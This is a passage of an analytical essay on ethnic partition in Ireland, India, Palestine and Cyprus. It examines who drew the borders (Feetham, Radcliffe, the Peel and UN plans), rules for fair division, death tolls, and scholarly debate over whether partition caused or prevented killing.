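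The complaint about awkward borders is weaker. One index compares the length of a state's border with the circumference of a circle of the same area, so a circle scores 1 and less compact shapes score higher. Palestine under British rule scored 1.5, while the Jewish state in the United Nations plan would have scored 3.3 and Israel within the 1949 armistice lines scored 2.1. Less compact states are harder to defend, but O'Leary concedes that compactness may matter less to military security than it once did.

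Defenders of partition can answer many of these objections by calling for a cleaner separation. Fearon doubted that this would work, and pointed to Azerbaijan. Armenian forces had won control of Nagorno-Karabakh and the land around it in the early 1990s. The resulting separation was relatively clean, but displaced Azeris were living in camps and developing a politics of revenge and return. The separation prevented a full-scale war for about 26 years but did not remove the reason for one, and Azerbaijan retook much of the territory in 2020 and the rest in 2023, when nearly all the Armenians fled.

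### Consent and complicity

Even if partition saved lives on balance, its opponents could still argue that nobody had the right to impose it. Nationalists in all four countries argued that division overrode the wishes of the majority. Irish nationalists added that Ireland had entered the union with Britain as a single unit, through its own parliament, and should be able to leave as one.

Defenders of partition reply that Ireland contained two nations, so one had no right to decide for both. O'Leary thinks only people who accept that there was a single nation will find the nationalist argument convincing. A vote cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about who should vote. Protestants were a minority in Ireland as a whole but a majority in the six counties, and Catholics were a majority in Derry, a city within those counties. O'Leary also doubts that outgoing empires and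 invading armies can divide a country justly. Advocates of an imposed settlement answer that imperfect justice is better than none.

The other moral objection concerns expulsion. O'Leary argues that Cyprus looks like Kaufmann's most successful case because its partition came with a planned and thorough expulsion, and that a writer who defends partition as a last resort can easily end up tacitly supporting such methods. The Prindle Institute reports a similar concern among scholars that partition legitimises ethnic cleansing. Fearon called internationally sponsored ethnic cleansing "loathsome". He objected that advocates often count only the dead, and wanted the serious harm of losing one's home for good weighed against the lives saved.

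Mearsheimer and Pape answer that population transfer was already happening. This is persuasive once expulsions have begun, but less so beforehand, when a militia may take an offer to organise the transfer as a sign that it can keep any territory it clears.

### Whether shared government must come first

A country that contains two nations may not need two states. O'Leary argues that partition is justified only if shared government is also undesirable, unworkable or unsafe, and that advocates tend to assume this without trying shared government. The leaders of the Ulster unionists, the Muslim League and the Zionists mostly refused to try it, although the League briefly accepted a plan for a loose Indian federation in 1946. Their refusal was decisive because Britain had declared that it would not coerce these minorities. O'Leary therefore considers the claim that partition was a last resort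 hollow. Cyprus, by contrast, tried shared government for three years.

He would put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes partition, and would consider it only with high confidence that genocide or mass expulsion would otherwise follow. Defenders of partition reply that war destroys the trust a shared government needs. They could add that if every alternative has to fail first, partition may come only after the killing it was meant to prevent.

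### Where the two sides part

The objections about consent and complicity do not depend on how any particular partition turned out. Much of the remaining dispute comes down to five questions:

| Question | Defenders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can a line be fair? | A tolerable line is possible, and better than continued war. | Any line strands people, and those who draw it have interests of their own. |
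| What causes the killing? | Authority collapses while hostile groups live intermingled. | The threat of division sets off a race for territory. |
| Must people move? | Yes, and an organised transfer is safer than flight. | Planning a transfer rewards expulsion and may provoke it. |
| What happens to residual minorities? | They are a danger mainly where too many remain. | They face discrimination and give both states a reason to keep quarrelling. |
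| Does the conflict end? | Separated groups have little left to fight over. | The dispute continues, often between states with armies. |

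## Who drew the borders and whether a fair line was possible

British governments gave the Irish and Indian borders to commissions chaired by lawyers. O'Leary divides the people who carry out partitions into proceduralists and paternalists. Proceduralists look for agreed rules and appoint judges and experts to apply them. Paternalists think the local parties will never agree, and want a strong outsider to impose a border quickly. Britain presented itself as a proceduralist, but its own appointee had the deciding say in each case.

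### The Irish Boundary Commission

Northern Ireland's six counties did not match any older unit. The historic province of Ulster had nine, with fairly even numbers of Catholics and Protestants. Four of them (Antrim, Down, Armagh and Londonderry) had Protestant majorities, and Parliament added Tyrone and Fermanagh, which had Catholic majorities. In 1919 unionists in the three excluded counties complained that every argument for leaving them out applied equally to Tyrone, Fermanagh and Derry city. According to O'Leary, Prime Minister David Lloyd George also recognised that nobody could justify the six-county line.

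During the treaty negotiations of 1921, Lloyd George offered the Irish delegates a commission that would redraw the border to fit the wishes of the population as closely as possible. Article 12 of the final treaty qualified this by counting the inhabitants' wishes only so far as they were compatible with economic and geographic considerations. The republican leaders Éamon de Valera and Michael Collins had proposed local plebiscites, but Arthur Griffith, who headed the delegation, accepted that a commission was "very much the same". Griffith assumed that the Free State would gain territory. Lloyd George took care not to contradict him, but assured the Ulster unionist leader, James Craig, of the opposite.

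The commission began work late in 1924 with three members. Eoin MacNeill represented the Free State, J. R. Fisher represented unionist opinion, and the British government chose the chairman, the South African judge Richard Feetham. Since the other two were likely to disagree, Feetham's reading of Article 12 would decide the border.

Richard Feetham, who chaired the Irish Boundary Commission, concluded that his task was to adjust the line between two existing territories, and that Northern Ireland must still be "recognizable as the same provincial entity" afterwards. He put economics and geography ahead of local wishes whenever they conflicted. In Tyrone, he reasoned that if he followed the majority's wishes, he would also have to transfer Derry city and much of County Londonderry because of geography and trade, and that this was too large a change. Derry and Newry had Catholic majorities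 and stood right on the border, but he judged that their economic ties were stronger with Northern Ireland. In south Down, he cited an unfinished reservoir that would supply Belfast.

The wording of Article 12 gave some support to that ranking, but the limit on how much territory could move was Feetham's own inference. That limit ruled out the transfers nationalists most wanted.

In November 1925 a newspaper published a leaked version of the Irish Boundary Commission's plan. It proposed only small changes, including the transfer of part of Donegal to Northern Ireland. About 31,000 people would have passed to the Free State and about 7,600 to Northern Ireland, but most of the 430,000 or so Catholics in the six counties would have remained in Northern Ireland. Eoin MacNeill, the Free State's commissioner, resigned, and the governments suppressed the report. The Free State accepted the existing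 border in return for a reduction in its debts.

### Radcliffe's five weeks

Cyril Radcliffe, a London barrister, had five weeks to draw the borders of Punjab and Bengal in 1947. Banglapedia's *Radcliffe Award* notes that the government set up the Bengal commission only after the provincial assembly had voted, so members chose partition without knowing where the border would run.

Mountbatten appointed a commission for each province on 30 June. Each had two judges nominated by the Muslim League and two nominated by the Congress, and Radcliffe chaired both. He had never been to India. The historian Chester writes in *The 1947 Partition* (2002) that this made him more attractive to the leaders, who equated ignorance of India with impartiality. The Pakistani scholar Cheema describes two rejected alternatives in *The Politics of the Punjab Boundary Award* (2000). Nehru objected that using the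 United Nations or the International Court of Justice would take too long. Jinnah suggested Britain's most senior judges, the Law Lords, but Mountbatten thought they were too old for the Indian summer.

The terms of reference required each commission to draw its line by "ascertaining the contiguous majority areas of Muslims and non-Muslims", while taking into account "other factors", which nobody defined. Sikhs understood these to include the taxes they paid, their military service, the land they had brought into cultivation and their holy places.

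Radcliffe arrived on 8 July and soon learned that he had to finish by 15 August. He protested, but Mountbatten, Nehru and Jinnah all insisted on the date. The Punjab commission held its public hearings in Lahore from 21 to 31 July. Radcliffe did not attend because the Bengal commission was sitting at the same time, but he read the record each day.

The four Punjab judges could not agree on a border. The Encyclopaedia of Sikhism's *Punjab Boundary Commission* describes the line each wanted. Mehr Chand Mahajan would have given India Lahore and Nankana Sahib, the birthplace of the founder of Sikhism. Teja Singh wanted the border farther west, along the River Chenab. The two Muslim judges supported the League's line, well to the east, which followed the River Sutlej as far as Ludhiana. Lahore, Amritsar and most of central Punjab lay between the rival claims.

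At their last meeting, Radcliffe told the judges, "Gentlemen, you have disagreed," and said that he would decide alone, according to the Encyclopaedia of Sikhism's *Radcliffe Award*. British legislators had already allowed for this through an amendment to the Indian Independence Bill, recorded in Hansard, that defined a commission's award as the decisions of its chairman. Chester argues that the equal numbers of nominees made the commission look balanced but made deadlock likely, and that including judges made a chaotic process look legitimate. The places went to lawyers instead of geographers, and none of the five Punjab commissioners knew the established procedures for drawing a boundary.

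Radcliffe submitted both awards on 12 August. By then Mountbatten had changed his mind and asked him to wait until after independence. When Radcliffe refused, Mountbatten withheld the awards until 16 August, when he showed them to the Indian and Pakistani leaders, and published them the next day. He said publicly that he did not want to spoil the celebrations, but Chester found from the minutes of Mountbatten's staff meeting that he mainly wanted to avoid making Britain look responsible for the disorder that would follow.

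The governor of Punjab, Evan Jenkins, had pleaded for advance notice, saying "even a few hours would be better than none". In some border areas people raised both flags, and Pakistani officials started work in places that turned out to be Indian. Geographic Insights' *Whims of History* (2020) describes the Pakistani flag flying in three districts of West Bengal until 18 August, and attributes the change to negotiations after independence. Late publication is a more likely explanation, because Radcliffe had finished the award by independence.

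### The disputed districts

Radcliffe's line in Punjab ran between Amritsar, which went to India, and Lahore, which went to Pakistan. The provisional division had put the district of Gurdaspur in Pakistan, but Radcliffe gave most of it to India, including two Muslim-majority subdistricts. Pakistani critics said he did this to give India a road to Kashmir. Chester points out that no all-weather road ran that way in 1947, and that India sent its first troops by air.

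Ferozepore district contained headworks, the structures that divert river water into canals, and one of those canals irrigated land in Pakistan. On 8 August Mountbatten's private secretary sent Jenkins a draft that placed the area in Pakistan. The final award gave it to India. Kaushik reports in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune* that Radcliffe showed Mountbatten the draft over lunch on 9 August and then changed it. In 1992 Radcliffe's secretary, Christopher Beaumont, publicly accused Mountbatten of interfering. Radcliffe had destroyed his papers before he left India, so the evidence remains circumstantial.

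Chester thinks Mountbatten may well have influenced the line. She also thinks Mountbatten's critics miss the point by assuming that partition was a rational, objective process, when Radcliffe was acting like a barrister for a client. But their complaint is stronger than she allows, because the government had presented Radcliffe as an independent arbiter, and both sides had promised in July to accept his award whatever it said.

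No line could have worked well for the Sikhs, who made up about 13 per cent of Punjab's population and had no clear majority in any well-defined territory. Mountbatten told a press conference in June that the Congress had proposed dividing Punjab mainly at the Sikhs' request, and that he was "astounded" to find that the plan split them into two nearly equal halves. He said he had looked for a better solution and found none.

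In Bengal, Radcliffe asked in his report whether a single state should hold Calcutta, and whether that state also had to hold neighbouring districts such as Khulna and Jessore. He gave Murshidabad to India despite its Muslim majority, and gave Khulna to Pakistan. According to Geographic Insights, Khulna was compensation, and keeping Calcutta's port navigable was a major reason for the exchange. The border also cut off Darjeeling and Jalpaiguri from the rest of West Bengal until India transferred a strip of Bihar to West Bengal in 1956. India and Pakistan disagreed about what Radcliffe's description of the border meant, and the United Nations' *Reports of International Arbitral Awards* includes a January 1950 ruling on the dispute.

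The population of the Chittagong Hill Tracts was only 3 per cent Muslim, but the area went to Pakistan because its economy depended on the neighbouring district of Chittagong. Calcutta, where only about a quarter of residents were Muslim, went to India even though it depended on a hinterland with a Muslim majority. One can defend either decision, but economic ties outweighed the local majority only in the first.

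Other considerations may explain the difference. Cheema notes that the Congress leader Vallabhbhai Patel said in 1950 that his party had agreed to partition on condition that India got Calcutta. In Live History India's *Five Weeks' Notice*, the journalist Kuldip Nayar recalls that Radcliffe told him in the 1970s he had nearly given Lahore to India, but realised this would leave Pakistan without a large city. O'Leary says Radcliffe always refused to give interviews about his work, so this account depends on Nayar's word. If it is accurate, Radcliffe was balancing the two countries' shares as well as identifying local majorities.

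### The Peel and United Nations maps

Britain instructed the Peel Commission of 1937 to investigate unrest in Palestine and recommend a policy. O'Leary says it exceeded its terms of reference by proposing partition, at the urging of Coupland, an Oxford historian on the commission. Its plan would have given Galilee and much of the coast to a Jewish state and most of the rest to an Arab state, while Britain kept Jerusalem and a corridor to the sea.

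Another British inquiry examined the Peel map in 1938. It estimated that the Jewish state would have about 305,000 Jews and 295,000 Arabs, while the Arab state would have nearly half a million Arabs and only a few thousand Jews. Because so many Arabs would live in the Jewish state, the Peel Commission had proposed moving people as well as drawing a border. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, had already objected in cabinet that Britain would have to impose the plan by force on behalf of a minority.

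The UN committee of 1947 faced much the same difficulty, though the Jewish population had grown. Its report gave these figures for its proposed map:

| | Jews | Arabs and others |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish state | 498,000 | 407,000 |
| Arab state | 10,000 | 725,000 |
| Jerusalem | 100,000 | 105,000 |

The table leaves out about 90,000 Bedouin in the Jewish state. With them included, Jews and Arabs there would have been almost equal in number. The General Assembly later moved the mainly Arab town of Jaffa to the Arab state, which reduced the Arab minority somewhat. The planners also expected immigration to enlarge the Jewish majority.

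The UN heard evidence on Palestine and tried to follow a procedure, but it had no force to carry out its partition plan, and only one side accepted the plan. Nobody adjusted the 1949 armistice lines to match where people wanted to live.

### The ceasefire lines in Cyprus

At the end of December 1963, the British general Peter Young drew the first dividing line in Cyprus to stop street fighting in Nicosia. He marked it on a map with a green pencil, roughly where the two sides had come to a standstill. United Nations peacekeepers took over the Green Line in 1964. The line did not yet divide the whole island. Many Turkish Cypriots had withdrawn into scattered enclaves, and armed men from both communities controlled the roads around them.

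Turkey proposed a line across the whole island soon afterwards. The UN mediator, Galo Plaza, rejected it in 1965, partly because thousands of people on both sides would have had to move. O'Leary notes that in August 1974 the Turkish army stopped its advance at the line Turkey had proposed. The army may have been protecting Turkish Cypriots who were in danger, but the border's route suggests that the army was also carrying out an existing plan. The line gave Turkish Cypriots a much larger share of the island than their share of its population.

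### What a boundary-drawer has to decide

Even a chairman who wanted only to be fair would have to choose which units to count. In the invented district of twenty villages, Reds are a majority overall. If the whole district goes to the Reds, 8,800 Greens will live under the other group's government. If the river becomes the border and the Greens get the east bank, 3,800 Greens and 5,000 Reds will, which is also 8,800 people. If each village joins the state of its own majority, the total falls to 4,000, but the border creates a patchwork of enclaves, the pattern that Posen thought encouraged attacks.

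Negotiators understood that the choice of territorial unit could affect where a border fell. The Muslim League's counsel in Punjab, Zafrullah Khan, used population figures for subdistricts because they helped his side more than figures for whole districts. In Ireland, the Free State wanted each poor-relief district across most of Northern Ireland to vote separately. O'Leary adds that Ulster unionists redrew local government boundaries to make the border area appear to consist of unionist districts.

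The boundary-drawer then has to find out what people want. A census is quick, but it records religion or language, and someone has to infer political preference from that. Many of Calcutta's Hindus belonged to the lowest castes, and Cheema reports that their organisations had allied with the Muslim League. He argues that the city might have chosen Pakistan in a free vote. The Congress also called the 1941 Punjab census unreliable, while the League defended it.

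A plebiscite lets people choose directly, but somebody must decide who votes, whether a simple majority is enough, and whether a town can opt out of the county around it. Officials can also allow a vote in one place but not another. Mountbatten arranged a referendum in the North-West Frontier Province but resisted one in Calcutta.

Population is rarely the only consideration in drawing a border. A single government had built Punjab's canals as one system, and Chester thinks no border would have let the two countries run them separately. Radcliffe wrote that the disruption of railways and water systems "ought in this instance to displace the primary claim of contiguous majorities". He gave India part of the Kasur subdistrict to limit the damage to one canal system, and hoped the two states would jointly control some of the works. He also intended Pakistan to have the Suleimanki headworks but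 was unsure whether his line matched the terrain, and Indian and Pakistani soldiers fought over the headworks within months.

Holy places are hard to divide because a group may care more about a site than about how many of its members live nearby. The UN plan for Palestine proposed putting Jerusalem under international authority. In Punjab, the Sikh holy place of Nankana Sahib went to Pakistan along with the Muslim-majority area around it.

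Defence had little influence on the border in India. Mountbatten later said he had advised Radcliffe to ignore it, and Radcliffe seems to have assumed that the two countries would be friends. Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief of the Indian army, had looked for a defensible frontier in 1946 and could not find one. This is a difficulty for Kaufmann's theory, which requires each group to end up with territory it can defend. A line that follows where people live may run across an open plain, and moving it to a river would leave more people on the wrong side.

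### Rules for a fair partition

In 1984, the political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed three criteria for an acceptable partition, which O'Leary uses as a test. All the affected groups should negotiate the division, it should share land and resources fairly, and the new states should be homogeneous, or at least much less divided than the old one.

None of the four partitions met the criterion of agreement. India came closest, because Congress and League leaders accepted the plan and promised to accept the border, but they had not yet seen it. Jinnah called the Punjab award unjust and even perverse, though he agreed to honour it. O'Leary thinks everyone affected is likely to consent only when little is at stake, as when a river changes course.

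Bengal did much better on land and homogeneity. O'Leary takes his population figures from Chatterji's *The Fashioning of a Frontier* (1999). They make an interesting comparison with the Irish census of 1911:

| | Population | Local minority | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided Bengal | 60.3 million | 26.4 million Hindus | 44% |
| West Bengal | 21.2 million | 6.1 million Muslims | 29% |
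| East Bengal | 39.1 million | 11.4 million Hindus | 29% |
| Undivided Ireland | 4.39 million | 1.15 million Protestants and others | 26% |
| Northern Ireland | 1.25 million | 430,000 Catholics | 34% |
| Twenty-six counties | 3.14 million | 327,000 Protestants and others | 10% |

West Bengal got about 36 per cent of Bengal's land and 35 per cent of its people, so each new province's share of the land almost exactly matched its share of the population. The division looks less generous to Hindus if we compare West Bengal's share of the land with their 44 per cent share of Bengal's population. Both provinces also became more homogeneous, which Northern Ireland did not. But O'Leary observes that one could also describe the result as two large Northern Irelands.

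Partition reduced the total number of people in a local minority by about a third in both Bengal and Ireland, from 26.4 million to 17.5 million in Bengal and from 1.15 million to about 757,000 in Ireland. By this measure the Irish border did as well as Radcliffe's, even though it left a much larger proportion of people in a minority on one side than on the other.

Jan and Birgitta Tullberg suggested more detailed rules in 1997. A border should leave as few people as possible in the wrong state, strand equal numbers from each group, and be as natural as possible. Each state should accept members of its own group who want to move there, and could evict members of the other group.

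The Tullbergs' critics asked why stranding equal numbers on each side should be fair when the populations are unequal. They thought each state should instead have the same ratio of wrongly placed to rightly placed people. These two reasonable rules rank the borders of Bengal and Ireland in opposite orders. Bengal's border meets the critics' standard almost perfectly but fails the Tullbergs', because it left nearly twice as many Hindus as Muslims on the wrong side. Ireland's comes closer to equal numbers, with about four stranded Catholics for every three stranded Protestants, but fails badly on proportion.

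The demand for natural borders is no easier to apply, because people who agree on it may still disagree about which river or ridge to use, and the obvious river may divide a single community. In Punjab, Radcliffe mostly chose existing administrative boundaries even where a river ran close by. This made the line easier to describe but did not settle the argument about where it should go.

The Tullbergs' rules on moving people attracted the strongest objections. O'Leary calls them appalling and notes that international law forbids such evictions. Allowing evictions would also undermine the rules about borders, because leaders who may evict the minority after partition have less reason to accept a line that leaves few people stranded, and more reason to claim extra land and empty it.

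Better borders were possible, but some of the obvious alternatives would have helped less than their supporters suggested. If Tyrone and Fermanagh had joined the Free State, about 114,000 Catholics would have become part of its majority, but about 91,000 Protestants would have become a minority there. The total number of people living as minorities on either side would have fallen by only about 23,000, or 3 per cent, though the Catholic share of Northern Ireland's population would have dropped to about 30 per cent. Transferring areas smaller than counties could have reduced the total further, but the border would have been more winding.

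Chester also doubts that a different line in Punjab would have been much better. She thinks the procedure was easier to improve. The leaders could have allowed time for surveys, marked the border on the ground, announced it before the transfer of power, and agreed how to share the canals. Any group could still have considered the line unjust, but officials and residents would at least have known which country they were in.

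## Whether partition caused the killing that came with it

Radcliffe's line cannot have caused the first massacres in Punjab, which took place in March 1947, four months before he arrived in India, though the prospect of a line may have helped to cause them. O'Leary argues that partition brought worse violence than what came before it in Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus, and he is right about the numbers. But during these partitions, British soldiers and police were leaving India and Palestine, armed groups were recruiting in all four countries, and foreign armies fought in Palestine and Cyprus.

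### The death tolls

The estimates in this table come from O'Leary. The percentages are only rough, because the population figures are too.

| | Deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1920–22 | 232 to 544 | 0.02 to 0.04% |
| India and Pakistan, 1947 | 200,000 to 500,000 (some estimates reach 2 million) | 0.05 to 0.13% (up to 0.5%) |
| Palestine, 1947–49 | About 6,000 Jews and over 10,000 Arabs | 0.8% |
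| Cyprus, 1974 | 6,000 Greek Cypriots, and 1,500 Turks and Turkish Cypriots, with 2,000 more Greek Cypriots missing | 1 to 1.5% |

The lower Indian figure comes from Penderel Moon, the British civil servant whose phrase Kumar borrowed, and the figure of 500,000 comes from the Indian judge G. D. Khosla. Nobody kept a register of the dead in 1947. Any estimate also depends on whether it includes refugees who died of hunger or disease on the road, or only people who were killed.

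The percentages for India and Pakistan make the violence look milder than it was, because most people there lived far from it. Punjab, including its princely states, had about 34 million people. If nearly all of the 200,000 to 500,000 deaths happened there, they amounted to between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of its population, close to the rates in Palestine and Cyprus. The tolls for those two countries include soldiers as well as civilians, and some other counts of the Greek Cypriot dead are lower than O'Leary's. Even so, Northern Ireland's rate was probably no more than a tenth of any of the others.

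### The order of events

In India the killing began a year before independence. On 16 August 1946 the Muslim League held a day of protest to demand Pakistan, and in Calcutta Muslims and Hindus killed several thousand people over the next few days. Muslims then attacked Hindus in the Noakhali district of eastern Bengal, and Hindus attacked Muslims in neighbouring Bihar. In February 1947 Britain announced that it would leave by June 1948. Punjab's coalition government, which had kept the League out of office, resigned ten days later, and Muslim crowds attacked Sikhs and Hindus in villages around Rawalpindi. The worst killing came in August and September, when armed Sikhs drove Muslims out of eastern Punjab and armed Muslims drove Sikhs and Hindus out of the west.

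O'Leary's argument that groups race to seize land before a border is settled fits Punjab fairly well. By the summer everyone knew the province would be divided, and both sides claimed the districts in the middle. Bihar is harder to explain this way because no plan under discussion would have divided it. Hindus were already a large majority there, so they had no territory to win by killing Muslims. Many of the attackers said they were avenging Noakhali. The demand for Pakistan may have set off the first killings in Calcutta, but revenge could then spread the violence to places that would not be divided.

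In Belfast the violence began in July 1920, while the Government of Ireland Bill was still before Parliament. Republicans in Cork had just shot dead a police commander whose family came from County Down, and Protestant workers responded by expelling thousands of Catholics from the shipyards. Rioting, shootings and bombings continued on and off for two years, with some of the worst months in the first half of 1922. The republican war against British forces killed about 1,500 people between 1919 and 1921, but O'Leary notes most of it took place outside Ulster. Partition gave unionists and republicans a new territory to fight over, although the killing in Cork suggests the wider war would have caused trouble in Belfast anyway.

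The timing of the violence in Palestine is the best evidence that partition caused killing. The Arab revolt of 1936 started before anyone in authority had proposed dividing the country, so partition was not its original cause. The rebels called off their general strike that October, shortly before the Peel Commission arrived. The commission recommended partition in July 1937, and by the autumn the revolt had resumed more violently than before. Ten years later, Arab gunmen attacked Jewish buses the day after the United Nations voted for its own partition plan. Jewish and Arab militias fought for more than five months, until Britain's mandate ended in May 1948 and neighbouring Arab states invaded.

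But the prospect of a new border does not always lead to a massacre. The boundary commissions for Bengal and Punjab had the same chairman, the same vague terms of reference and the same late announcement, yet in August 1947 Bengal was much quieter. Gandhi was in Calcutta, and his fast that September helped stop a new outbreak of rioting there. VoxDev's *Drawing the line* reports that by the 1951 censuses few Muslims remained in Indian Punjab and few Hindus or Sikhs in West Pakistan, while the minorities in the east had shrunk much less.

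The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Partition and Its Discontents* points out that Britain had also separated Burma from India in 1937 without large-scale violence. This case is weaker evidence, because the border followed an existing provincial boundary and did not cut through territory that two groups claimed.

### Whether Britain's departure was to blame

Kaufmann blamed the violence in Ireland, India and Palestine on the loss of British soldiers and police, while O'Leary blamed it on the creation of two governments instead of one.

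Ireland is an odd case for Kaufmann to include, at least for Belfast, because Britain never left Northern Ireland and had troops in the city throughout. Control of the police, however, passed to the new unionist government in November 1921. That government relied on the Ulster Special Constabulary, which was almost entirely Protestant, and many Catholics feared its members as much as they feared the rioters. But Northern Ireland had by far the lowest death rate of the four, and it was the only one where the imperial army stayed. This is what we would expect if Kaufmann were right that soldiers keep the killing down.

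The killing in Calcutta supports his view in a different way. British troops were stationed in and around the city when it began in August 1946, so their presence alone did not prevent it. The authorities were slow to deploy them, and the killing died down once they did. By then Bengal's police answered to an elected government led by the League, and many Hindus accused that government of favouring Muslim rioters.

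Palestine fits his explanation best. Britain still had tens of thousands of soldiers there when the fighting started, but it used them mainly to protect its withdrawal. It refused to enforce the United Nations plan, which, as Johnson notes in *Partitions*, it did not ultimately support. Jewish and Arab leaders could both see that the territory would soon belong to whoever could hold it.

The two causes are almost impossible to separate in Punjab. Partition forced officials to divide the army, the police and the civil service between India and Pakistan in about ten weeks, just when Punjab most needed them to keep order. Many policemen were waiting to move across the border, and some joined the attacks. The government set up a joint military force to protect the border districts, but it was far too small and lasted only a month. If Britain had left a single Indian government in charge, the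 police and the regiments could at least have stayed together. This is probably the strongest argument for O'Leary's view.

The argument that partition caused the killing is not decisive, because people also fight over who controls a single government. The violence of March 1947 followed the fall of a ministry that governed the whole of Punjab. Many Sikhs and Hindus feared that the Muslim League would replace it, and they might have feared a League government just as much in an undivided province.

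O'Leary himself attributes the collapse of security in Northern Ireland after 1969 to the unionist government's loss of control, not to the mixing of Catholics and Protestants in itself. If losing control could have that effect then, it could also have had it in 1947.

Both explanations may well be true. The prospect of partition gave people a reason to drive their neighbours out, and weak or partisan policing let them do it. Kaufmann is right that a determined army could have saved many lives in Punjab. But he cannot treat the withdrawal as unrelated to partition, because dividing the country also meant dividing the forces that kept order.

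### Organised groups and the veterans of the Second World War

Many of the attackers in 1947 belonged to organised bands, and a large number had been soldiers, though crowds also did some of the killing. In *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, Jha and Wilkinson (2012) examined whether what these men learned at war affected their actions at home.

Jha and Wilkinson compared districts by how much combat their veterans had seen. Comparing them by number of veterans would not have been enough, because the British Indian Army had long preferred to recruit from certain communities, especially in Punjab, and those communities might have behaved differently in 1947 even if none of their men had gone to war. Soldiers had little say in whether the army sent their unit to the front, so Jha and Wilkinson treated these assignments as arbitrary. Two similar districts could therefore end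 the war with very different amounts of combat experience, for reasons that had nothing to do with local politics.

They found that in ethnically mixed districts, more combat experience among the veterans went with more ethnic cleansing of the minority and more immigration by the veterans' own group, but fewer deaths as the minority was driven out. There was less ethnic cleansing where the minority's own veterans had seen more combat, and where the two groups did complementary work and so depended on each other.

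Jha and Wilkinson conclude that groups used ethnic cleansing and immigration to gain political control, and that combat had taught veterans how to organise and make a threat believable. In the invented district of twenty villages, thirty raiders can empty a village. The villagers may leave before anyone fires if the raiders are experienced soldiers who arrive in good order, but they may stay and fight if the raiders are an undisciplined crowd, and many more people may die.

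Organised groups help to explain the expulsions but may not explain the death toll, because the most experienced veterans seem to have driven people out with less killing. The worst killing may have happened where attackers were strong enough to attack a village but too badly organised to frighten people into leaving. This is a guess, but it would explain why the study found more expulsion together with fewer deaths.

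The study cannot show whether partition caused the violence, because every district it covers was undergoing partition. But its findings make it harder to believe that the violence was just a spontaneous outburst of hatred. The attackers seem to have had political goals, and they were less successful when the minority could fight back. This is consistent with both O'Leary's race for territory and Posen's security dilemma.

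### Cyprus between 1963 and 1974

Cyprus is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that living side by side caused the violence. Kaufmann sensibly did not blame British withdrawal there, since three fairly quiet years followed Britain's departure in 1960. According to Lindley's *Historical, Tactical, and Strategic Lessons from the Partition of Cyprus*, the revolt against British rule in the 1950s killed about 600 people, or roughly one Cypriot in a thousand. Armed groups killed some of these people within their own communities, including informers and left-wingers.

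On 30 November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution that would have reduced or abolished the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes and quotas. Turkey rejected them on 16 December, and fighting broke out in Nicosia five days later. Over the following months it killed several hundred people, most of them Turkish Cypriots.

Lindley considers what happened next about as close to a textbook security dilemma as real events come. Both communities had been stockpiling weapons since independence. When the shooting started, Turkish Cypriots fled to villages and neighbourhoods that their own fighters guarded, and the number of mixed villages fell from 114 in 1960 to 48 in 1970. Lindley relies on the detailed research of Richard Patrick, who found that the great majority left only after Greek Cypriots had killed, abducted or harassed people in or near their homes. In some Greek Cypriot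 accounts, Turkish Cypriot leaders instead organised the move to prepare for partition.

The next ten years fit the theory less well. The Turkish Cypriots now lived in scattered enclaves, the pattern Posen thought most likely to lead to war. Between 1964 and 1967 the Greek and Greek Cypriot side had about 33,000 men under arms, and the Turkish side about 13,000. But Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that violence between the communities almost stopped after 1964. The main exception was in November 1967, when the Greek Cypriot National Guard attacked two villages and killed more than twenty Turkish Cypriots, and Turkey nearly invaded. From 1968 until the coup of 1974, the violence was among Greek Cypriots, as the underground group EOKA B attacked moderates who supported a negotiated settlement.

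Carter Johnson had used the same history to argue that partition fails when the separation is incomplete. Cyprus was partly divided in 1964, and fighting returned. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that the 1974 war came from the coup and the invasion, not from frightened villagers attacking their neighbours first. They think the earlier calm lasted because Turkey had credibly threatened to intervene if Greek Cypriots attacked the Turkish Cypriots. United Nations peacekeepers, who numbered almost 6,400 in the spring of 1964, probably helped too.

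This does not show that the mixed population of 1963 could have lived in peace, because by the late 1960s most Turkish Cypriots had moved to enclaves. A supporter of Kaufmann could say that this partial separation had calmed the island, but Kaufmann's theory requires separate areas that each group can defend. The enclaves could not have held out for long against the much larger forces around them, and were safe mainly because Turkey was about forty miles away. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl therefore explain these years better, while Lindley's account of the security dilemma fits the winter of 1963–64 well.

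Posen's argument about kin states also helps explain Turkey's decision to invade. If the coup had led to union with Greece, any later attempt to rescue the Turkish Cypriots would have meant attacking Greece itself, so Turkey could not count on having another chance. This explains the first landing better than it explains the second offensive. Within three days of the landing, both the junta in Athens and Nicos Sampson, the president it had installed in Cyprus, had lost power, but Turkey still went on to take far more land.

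In Ireland, India and Palestine, killing began while politicians and officials were still discussing a border. In Cyprus in 1974, the Turkish army's campaign produced both the border and much of the killing, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other.

### What would have happened without partition

Historians can establish roughly how many people died and when the killing began, and they can compare Punjab with Bengal or one district with another. They cannot know how many people would have died in an undivided Punjab, which is as much a problem for O'Leary as for Kaufmann.

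Anyone who argues that the Indian partition saved lives has to believe that an undivided India risked a civil war deadlier than partition itself. Suppose partition caused 500,000 deaths, and an undivided India would have had a one in four chance of civil war. Partition then saved lives on average only if that war would have killed more than two million people. If the chance was one in two, the war would have had to kill more than one million.

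Those numbers are large but not absurd. Britain left Nigeria undivided in 1960, and the civil war that began there seven years later killed at least half a million people out of roughly 55 million. A war that killed the same share of undivided India's population would have killed more than three million. But India after partition still had tens of millions of Muslims and dozens of large language groups, and it has never had a nationwide civil war. The two countries' histories therefore support opposite conclusions about what would have happened in an undivided India. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune concludes from the history of the region that other outcomes were plausible and had real support at the time. That is a good reason to doubt that partition was inevitable, but it does not show whether the alternatives would have been less violent.

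In Ireland, far fewer deaths would have been enough to make the alternative worse than partition. Before the First World War, unionists had formed a private army of about 100,000 men and smuggled in rifles to resist Home Rule. If Britain had tried to put them under a parliament in Dublin, even a brief rebellion could have killed more than the few hundred people who died in Northern Ireland between 1920 and 1922. Ireland is perhaps the most plausible case of partition saving lives in the short run, but we cannot be sure, because the unionists may have been partly bluffing.

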